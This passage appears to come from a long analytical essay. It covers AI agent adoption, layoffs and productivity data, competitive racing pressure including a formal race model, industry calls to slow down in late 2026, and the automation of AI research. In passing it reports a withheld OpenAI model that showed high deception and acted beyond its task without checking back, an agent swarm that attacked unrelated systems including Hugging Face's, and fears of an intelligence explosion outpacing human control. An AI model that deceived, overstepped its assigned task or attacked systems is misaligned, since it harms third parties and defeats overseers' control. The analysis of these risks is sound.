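The stages overlap, because developers learn from what happens when people use their products. In *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, Steve Newman contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any person after three hours of training, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for about 20 years. AlphaZero could practise against itself, while each version of the car needed painstaking road trials. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lot of valuable work to be more like driving than chess, partly because much of what staff know is unwritten.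 Programming is closer to chess than most office work is, because a computer can run the tests. This helps explain why agents became useful in programming first.

Their historical case is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David studied and Newport summarises in *On the Dynamo and Email*. Around 1900, most factories had one large steam engine, which drove all the machines through overhead shafts, belts and pulleys. When owners bought electric motors, they first tried to fit them into this arrangement. The better design, a small motor on each machine, took decades to become common. It let owners arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the shaft, but they had to redesign the factory to benefit. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is in roughly the same position as owners who fitted electric motors into the old layout.

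Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they cite a survey in which most American doctors used AI, though this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors have had much better systems since then, so the figures show how cautious the profession was at the time, but not necessarily how it uses AI now.

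Narayanan and Kapoor think AI won't replace software engineers, even though programming has few regulatory barriers. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) compares knowledge work to a sandwich whose three layers are deciding what to make, making it and delivering it. AI mainly shortens the middle layer. Suppose a ten-week project has three weeks of deciding, four of writing code and three of delivering. If an agent writes the code in two days, the project takes 6.4 weeks. Making the agent ten times faster would then save less than two more days.

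They argue that better AI alone won't overcome the resistance of the two outer layers. That seems too strong, because agents can already test code and help release it, and writing code quickly also makes some decisions easier. For example, a team that can build three versions in a day can see which one customers prefer. Accountability is harder to hand over to agents, since a customer who loses money will want a person or company to answer for it.

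### Whether agents could speed up their own adoption

An agent might fit into a job as it already exists, reading the same emails and asking colleagues the same questions as the person it replaces. Employers would then not have to rebuild their workplaces, as factory owners did for the electric motor, which could not adapt to them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this view, citing Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Future systems might also learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment, for example by writing the software that connects them to an old database. Newman adds that a few nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries could adopt agents early and outcompete the rest.

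AI also spreads through equipment that people already own. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) attributes AI's rapid adoption partly to this and partly to ease of use, since anyone can start by typing or speaking. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but one of their own examples suggests a larger effect. Almost a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Then the GPT-5 update removed the need to choose a model manually, and use rose dramatically.

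Other barriers would remain. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) argues that agents in an organisation will face much the same difficulties as people, such as finding out who has the relevant knowledge, who can overrule whom and who can approve a decision. Faster agents could make these problems worse. If one team starts producing a week's work in an hour, every team that depends on it has to adjust its plans far more often.

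The case for faster adoption is much stronger for job-level agents than for the task-level agents that companies could buy in 2026. A job-level agent could get round many obstacles as a new employee does, by asking questions and remembering the answers. Existing agents were poor at this, and feedback helped them only a little in the *Continual Learning Exam*. Slow adoption of task-level agents is therefore weak evidence about how quickly better ones would spread. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens similarly argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Better agents would still face legal barriers, because an agent can't give itself permission to prescribe drugs.

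Narayanan and Kapoor have become more open to one exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the design of AI systems. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to it. They expected obstacles outside the technology to limit its effects even if it happened, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was defending the framework "unless and until" there was a discontinuity of this kind, and said we should take the possibility seriously. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a nonprofit to gather evidence on recursive self-improvement and on diffusion. They still expected human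 and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do.

Rapid progress in AI since 2025 doesn't refute their argument, because they never predicted that capabilities would stall. They wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. Evidence that workplaces are changing quickly would count against their argument.

### Using AI and delegating to agents

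Most adoption surveys ask whether someone has used AI, which could mean correcting one email or running a team of agents all day. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, 40% of US employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use covered only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours, which implies a gain of about 25% in each hour of use. At that rate, using AI for a fifth of all work hours would raise productivity by about 5%. Agents could add much more, because they can work while the person does something else.

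The same study found that generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that personal computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people used each technology. They think AI may have spread more slowly by some measures.

Official business surveys have a similar limitation, because a company can count as an AI user without running any agents. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, found growing use of AI in Eurostat's statistics on European enterprises, the OECD's data on firms and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. They did not combine the figures, because the sources cover different populations and define AI use differently. They distinguish using AI tools from building them into a company's processes and from delegating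 economic decisions and tasks to agents. They could not measure delegation directly, because nobody has comparable worldwide data on which tasks companies delegate or how often people override the results.

The best evidence that people delegate work to agents comes from AI companies' own products, such as Claude Code's move to automatic approval, and it mostly concerns programmers. Staff at AI companies delegate even more, but they are not typical employees.

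Personal agents have reached many people quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is under 3% of the two countries' population, and people who set up an account may not have given the agent any work. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point, that "deployment is not diffusion", and want to know how many people use a product, for how long and for what.

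Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which would be hard to explain if its customers were only experimenting. Yet that revenue, at $68 billion a year, equals about 0.1% of what the world's workers earn. Adoption can therefore look very fast or very slow, depending on whether one measures its growth or its share of all work.

None of these measures distinguishes assistance from replacement. If agents let a team of programmers produce 25% more, the company could keep everyone and build more software, or produce the same amount with a fifth fewer people. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that too much AI research aims at replacement, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science. We need data on jobs to find out what employers have chosen.

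### Layoffs and missing jobs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. The bank thought AI was holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimated that construction employment connected to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend, although people laid off from fields like graphic design can't easily move into that work.

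A count like this relies on companies' explanations of their own layoffs. A company that hired too many people might blame AI, since investors may prefer to hear that it is becoming more efficient. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "AI washing" and give Block, Snap and Intuit as examples, according to Summarised Essays' *Why AI Hasn't Replaced Software Engineers* (2026). Other companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid a backlash, which would make the count too low. In March 2025 New York became the first US state to add a box about AI to the notices that companies file before large layoffs. Willison (2026) cites the first year of filings among the evidence that AI isn't causing mass unemployment. Neither layoff notices nor Goldman's count can include people whom companies never hired.

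*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the organisation RAISE US. The study estimated that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the growth of 2005 to 2019 would have predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that used AI widely, the share of job postings that were entry-level was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, so an average of 20%, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The entry-level share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

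The study's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports them, because the leading model in April 2023 was GPT-4, whose time horizon was about three and a half minutes, so agents can't have caused the start of the decline. The estimate also depends on the assumed growth trend. If white-collar employment would otherwise have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend after 2019, the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs would fall by about 700,000.

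The entry-level figures are better evidence of an effect from AI, because the decline is concentrated in industries that use it. But those industries may have overhired more during the pandemic, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. If it did, companies could be cutting the jobs in which people learn to check an agent's work, the problem that Catalini and colleagues describe.

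Unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That rules out mass unemployment, but many office jobs could still have been lost if many of the people affected found other work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if programmers have escaped mass layoffs, most other professions should be even safer because they have more regulatory protection. That holds only if demand for those professions' work can also grow. Companies may want much more software when it gets cheaper, but cheaper claims processing doesn't increase the number of claims an insurer receives.

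### Productivity and GDP

If agents were already doing a large share of office work, we would expect output per hour to rise unusually fast. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that agents have not had a large effect so far.

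Productivity figures can't rule out a small gain from generative AI. The estimates for 2024 implied a total gain of less than one percentage point, and productivity growth can change by that much for unrelated reasons. Companies may also spend time and money reorganising before they see any benefit, as factory owners did when they switched to electric power. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that some inventions raise productivity growth only temporarily. The light bulb left output per hour permanently higher, but growth returned to normal once everyone had one. Other technologies have longer-lasting effects, and they consider it uncertain which kind generative AI will be. One year of figures isn't enough to settle the question.

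The AI boom has affected GDP more clearly through construction than through the use of agents. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because most of the money is spent on imports. When an American company installs a server made abroad, GDP accounts add the server to investment and then subtract it as an import. This helps reconcile Furman's figure with the St. Louis Fed's estimate that AI investment supplied almost 40% of US growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

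Neither figure measures how much work agents do, since a data centre adds to GDP during construction even if nobody uses it. The extra spending that follows a stock market boom depends on investors' expectations of AI, which could be wrong. Furman called the signs of actual productivity gains "debatable and not large".

### Building agents while workplaces lag behind

Slow adoption would delay most of these economic effects, but it wouldn't necessarily delay the building of more capable agents. A company can build them with chips, researchers, training tasks and money, even if hospitals and banks haven't reorganised to use them. Even the revenue that might justify Anthropic's valuation is tiny compared with the world's total wages, so AI companies could keep paying for research while agents did only a small share of the economy's work. AI companies can also use new agents themselves long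 before most other employers do.

Slow adoption by workplaces could still hold back AI development. If sales grew too slowly, Anthropic could not meet its spending commitments, and lenders might refuse to finance the next round of data centres. Developers would also get less feedback from real use, which Narayanan and Kapoor think AI needs in order to improve. The shortage of feedback would matter more for work such as negotiation or management than for programming and mathematics, where developers can create and score training tasks themselves.

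Carlsmith's Possibility premise could therefore come true while most offices still looked much as they did in 2025. His Incentives premise doesn't require wide adoption either, because a few eager customers can make an agent worth building. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so slow diffusion gives governments and companies time to respond. Their argument is persuasive for harms that grow with the number of workplaces using agents, such as lost jobs, but less so for an agent that surpasses every human hacker, because it could do great damage with a single user.

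## Whether competition pushes companies towards more autonomous systems

Companies build agents because customers will pay for them, but those customers can leave for a rival whose agent needs less supervision. People who worry about AI often argue that the risk of losing customers will push companies to build more autonomous systems than their leaders think wise. September 2026 is a good test of this argument because the heads of several leading companies backed slower progress that month, and some of the same companies launched new agents and models within weeks.

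### How the pressure would work

Suppose two companies sell similar agents, and one releases a version that stops for approval less often. This saves its customers staff time, so some of the other company's customers switch. The first company uses the added revenue to rent more computing power and train a better model, which attracts more customers. The second company now has less money to catch up. Its leaders can make their own agent ask for approval less often, or shorten the tests they run before each release. They may do so before losing any customers if they expect the rival to move first.

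METR's growth rate gives a rough estimate of how far a company sets itself back by delaying a release. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that holds back a finished model for one month is selling an agent with a horizon about 18% shorter than it could offer. A three-month delay makes it 44% shorter. With open models only about four months behind, a longer delay could leave a company charging for an agent no better than one that anyone can download. But if every company waits for the same three months, none of them falls behind the others. If this argument is right, companies will move faster than they would choose to as a group.

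Competition may not push companies towards more autonomous systems, because customers don't always choose the most autonomous product. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within hours of each other on 22 September, and that both competed on price. Anthropic said its Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the promotional price of GPT-5.6. An economist at the finance company Ramp told Nolan that the price war was making it harder for both companies to profit from their models.

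In *Cheap, powerful AI models are increasing usage*, Mills (2026) describes a general shift from competing on the best model to competing on cost. Lower prices reduce the revenue that the rest of the chain depends on, unless customers buy enough more to make up the difference. They also make it cheaper to run many agents, so price competition can increase how much work agents do without making any single agent more autonomous.

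### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a small mathematical model of the worry about racing, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down.

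The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

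*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 2, meaning capability can vary between teams by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
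|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model. More surprisingly, information can raise it too, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

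Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. With μ at 5, *e* at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or *e* for real companies. The model also has a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can lose one round and win the next. That should make them less tempted to skip precautions. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but real customers may prefer a safer product.

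The finding about information complicates the case for companies being more open, because they can already see from published test scores how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another, and that teams that do could agree to take more precautions than they otherwise would.

### Military advantage, curiosity and prestige

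Some of the pressure would remain even if nobody could make money from agents. Chan and colleagues argue that an army might want more agentic systems because they could act faster than an enemy who waits for human decisions. Once one country had them, others might have to adopt them too. Their paper quotes a British defence strategy that calls AI an area of "geostrategic competition".

Curiosity and prestige are other proposed motives. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", although he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that creating beings far more intelligent than people could be "the greatest intellectual achievement of all time". Impressive systems help researchers' careers and help companies hire, and governments may want them to show what their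 countries can do.

Curiosity better explains why people study agents than why a company would let a product delete files without asking. The military motive matters more for any attempt to slow down, because an agreement between companies would not affect it. In the race model, two hostile governments would have *e* close to 1.

### The personal agents of September 2026

Meta's Muse agent topped the download charts soon after its release and moved markets, according to *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026). Within weeks, on 29 September, OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots. A user gives a dot a goal and limits on what it can do alone. The dot then works in the background on its own cloud computer and contacts the user when it needs attention.

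OpenAI's and Meta's agents can both have access to a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). Meta started with ordinary consumers and OpenAI with expensive subscriptions, but each soon moved towards the other's customers. Meta connected Muse to tools for small businesses on the day OpenAI launched Dots. Fortune reported that by December OpenAI had opened Dots to people paying $20 a month.

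Muse probably influenced how OpenAI timed and sold Dots more than its decision to build them. Dots came out only a few weeks after Muse, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI designed and built them in that time. OpenAI also held most of its launches back for an event that it runs every year. The releases still look a lot like a race, and *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had worked long hours to get the launches ready.

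OpenAI also kept some human approval. A dot has to ask before it changes a password, permanently deletes data or installs software, and users can add their own rules. This resembles the cheaper arrangement in the earlier approval example, where a person checks only the risky steps. In this case, competition coincided with more autonomy on routine steps, while people kept control of some of the most dangerous ones.

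### The model OpenAI held back

The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October. People had expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI gave up a more autonomous model while competing with Meta over autonomous products, so competition does not always lead a company to release its most autonomous system.

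The decision probably hurt OpenAI's business less than it might seem. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* explains that Dots could still launch less than a day later because they ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited roughly a month longer for a better model. An agent that ignores the limits of its task is also a bad product as well as a dangerous one, particularly if it can read the user's email. The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people.

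### Calls to slow down

In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He also warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom".

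His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. For the second step, Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from the US government. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some of its advantage, as the race argument predicts.

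The price-cutting releases of 22 September, about ten days after the essay, show how much competition a slowdown of this kind would leave in place. They are consistent with the essay, since Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting training, and neither company presented its new models as a major step up in capabilities.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and slower improvement could count as less. But public statements aren't necessarily an agreement, and two of the companies cut their prices four days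 after the lawsuit.

Whatever its outcome, the case gives companies a reason to be careful about the talks they would need to slow down together. A company can still slow down alone, but then it bears the whole commercial cost. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The US government offered a milder measure, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was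 considering whether to make the commitments binding. Audits may catch a dangerous model before release, but they don't stop companies from competing to build the next model.

Some employees had already lost confidence in their companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. People who give up such jobs probably believe what they say, and they have seen more than outsiders. But two resignations don't show what most staff think, and a company can act irresponsibly because of overconfidence or bad management as well as competition.

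Hiring can also push companies towards caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Most of the evidence for it is his own account. In October, Yoshua Bengio instead urged staff who care about safety to leave the leading companies.

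### Pressures towards less autonomy

A company that removes human approval also takes on more responsibility for what goes wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence.

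Liability for mistakes can give employers a financial reason to keep human checking. In the earlier break-even example, an employer could save $75 a task by dropping the remaining hour of checking. But if that hour prevents a $100,000 mistake once in every thousand tasks, it avoids an average of $100 a task in losses. Dropping it would then save the employer money only if the employer could leave those losses with customers.

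To cover the same rare loss, an insurer would have to charge at least $100 a task, so the company would pay a regular bill instead. However, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. A company without cover risks losing the full $100,000, which is a particular problem for small firms.

Regulation can keep a product out of a market. OpenAI did not offer Dots in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK at launch, which together have more than 500 million people. Forlini suggests that strict privacy law could be the reason, because an agent that remembers its user's conversations and decisions probably collects an immense amount of data. Chan and colleagues described the development of agentic systems in 2023 as effectively unregulated. By late 2026, regulation seemed to affect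 where companies sold agents more than whether they built them.

Distrust is harder to measure. Millions of people set up Muse accounts despite concerns about how much data it collects. Businesses may be harder to win over, because many were asking for better evidence that AI was worth the cost.

Costly failures may slow companies down more than Chan and colleagues expected. The Hugging Face incident helped persuade the head of a rival company to call for a slowdown, even though it caused little economic damage. However, it did not stop OpenAI from launching Dots.

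Most of these restraints work best when the people harmed can identify the company responsible and make it pay. They give companies good reasons to have agents ask before deleting a customer's data, but much less reason to prevent harm spread across many people or a disaster that costs more than the company could pay.

### Whether the direction is inevitable

In January 2026 Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Quartz reported that he called the trillions of dollars at stake a trap. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing development was infeasible and also undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

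In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) replies that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Chan and colleagues discuss a related objection, that people who treat progress as inevitable stop holding developers accountable and see less reason to regulate them.

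Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, made one of the best-known cases for restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed technologies that people have held back despite their apparent value, including human cloning, gene drives and nuclear power. She also argued that an arms race is the wrong comparison if the winner is likely to die along with everyone else, because slowing down is then in each competitor's own interest. That argument applies only to competitors who believe the danger is that high, and one who puts the risk at 1% and expects a rival to take it may still prefer to race.

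Her examples show that a valuable technology can stay unbuilt or spread slowly for decades, but some are poor guides to agents. Human cloning, for example, had no large industry behind it when governments restricted it. Nuclear power is a closer match because it was already a big business when public fear and regulation held it back in many countries. But those countries could burn coal or gas instead, whereas a company that wants to automate office work may have no comparable substitute for an agent.

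The two sides are closer than the word "inevitable" suggests. Amodei also writes that the risks depend heavily on people's choices, and his legislative proposals include speed limits on AI that improves itself. They mostly disagree about who can make the choice. If a single company stops, its rivals take its customers and agents still get better. A government that can bind all the companies in its territory has much more control, although it can't bind developers abroad. Cheng (2026) likewise notes in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration after the leading companies had called for a slowdown.

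### Telling pressure from belief

Competition and belief in AI's benefits often lead to the same decisions. Amodei says he works on AI because it could cure most major diseases, and someone who believes that has a reason to hurry even without rivals. A company with no competitors would still want to sell agents that save employers money. The launch of a more autonomous product is therefore weak evidence about why a company built it.

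The timing of safety tests would be more useful. If competition drives releases, companies should spend less time testing a model when a rival has just launched a stronger one, and more when they are well ahead. Companies driven by belief in the benefits would have no obvious reason to adjust testing time to what rivals do. Outsiders would need to know when each model finished training and how long its tests took, which the new outside evaluators may be able to find out. Companies' internal messages would also help, and the antitrust suit could reveal some of them if it gets far enough.

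Companies' reactions to laws that bind everyone would be another good test of whether competition makes them hurry. Executives who hurry only because of their rivals should welcome a limit on the pace of development that applies to every company, while those who think people die because of each month of delay should oppose it. Amodei's proposals fit the first pattern, but Anthropic was ahead, and a limit can protect the leading company from those behind it. Support for the same limit from a company that was behind would be much more convincing.

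## Automating AI research itself

An agent that could do AI research would be a product to sell, like most agents, but it would also help its maker build the next agent sooner, so a small lead over rivals could grow with each new model. This possible speedup is also the main reason to suspect that AI will progress faster than forecasts based on past trends predict.

AI companies have other reasons to automate their own research before other people's jobs. They can give a new agent to their staff as soon as it works, without waiting for a hospital or bank to reorganise, and they can often use a score to judge whether an experiment succeeded. The savings could also be very large. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a discovery that let the company do the same work with 10% less compute would save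 up to $1 billion a quarter.

The companies are open about this aim. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman expected OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought in 2025 that one was a few years away.

OpenAI says an automated researcher could also work on making AI safe, but admits that it does not yet know how to automate the whole process safely. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves faster than people can control it, because safety research might not speed up as much as the rest of AI research.

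### A simple model of the feedback loop

Whether better AI would keep speeding up AI research depends on two opposing effects. More research produces faster progress, but each advance uses up some of the easier ideas. A simple growth model puts these together:

*g* = *k* × *R*^λ / *A*^β

*A* is how good AI software is, *g* is its growth rate, *R* is the research input and *k* is a constant. λ is usually below 1, because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

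If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research input doubles the growth rate. If β is also 0.5, the growth rate returns to its original level once *A* has quadrupled. A one-off boost to research input therefore speeds up progress only temporarily, and companies have sustained it by hiring more people and buying more compute.

If AI does the research, the input can grow without more hiring. In the simplest case, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the model becomes

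*g* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows how much difference this makes when the first doubling of *A* takes four months.

| λ − β | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for the eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 months | 1 month |
| 0 | 40 months | 4 months |
| −0.2 | 81 months | 16 months |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 31 months. Something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop the acceleration before then.

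In a July note from METR (2026), two of its researchers called the first case "self-sustaining acceleration". They avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any help that AI gives to AI research, which companies already get, while others use it for research that runs without people. They thought the effect of better models on the speed of algorithmic progress was the most uncertain part of the loop, and described their own estimates as very loose.

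The assumption that *R* rises in proportion to *A* may also be too optimistic, because research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, ten times as much labour raises *R* only about 3.2-fold, the square root of ten. Progress then accelerates only if λ is more than twice β.

### The steps that AI does not speed up

Amdahl's law limits the gain from automating only part of the research. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

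1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as fast, compared with 5.3 times as fast if AI does 90% of the work at that speed.

Figures on how much code AI writes are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. This would mean engineers were finishing eight times as many projects only if each project still needed the same amount of code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that people would never have got round to. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have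 taken a person four years.

METR (2026) analysed the eightfold rise in July and found two possible explanations, which can't be distinguished by the amount of code alone. Coding might have become at least 23 times as fast, with researchers moving most of their time to other work that limits their progress. Or coding might have sped up much less, with researchers writing more code because extra code is very useful to them.

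### The view inside OpenAI

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that, by its own measurements, it had met the target. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes this as a system that works under human supervision, so meeting the target wouldn't necessarily mean AI was running the research.

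Its researchers' use of agents had grown quickly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. One agent running around the clock is enough to account for three eight-hour workdays a day, and the figure doesn't measure what agents achieve.

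The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI, a closer measure of research output, reached a record in August, though the company's supply of compute had also grown a great deal. Researchers asked one another for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its regular sessions to troubleshoot experiments. OpenAI concluded that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research but didn't estimate by how much. It expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

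### METR's assessment of Anthropic

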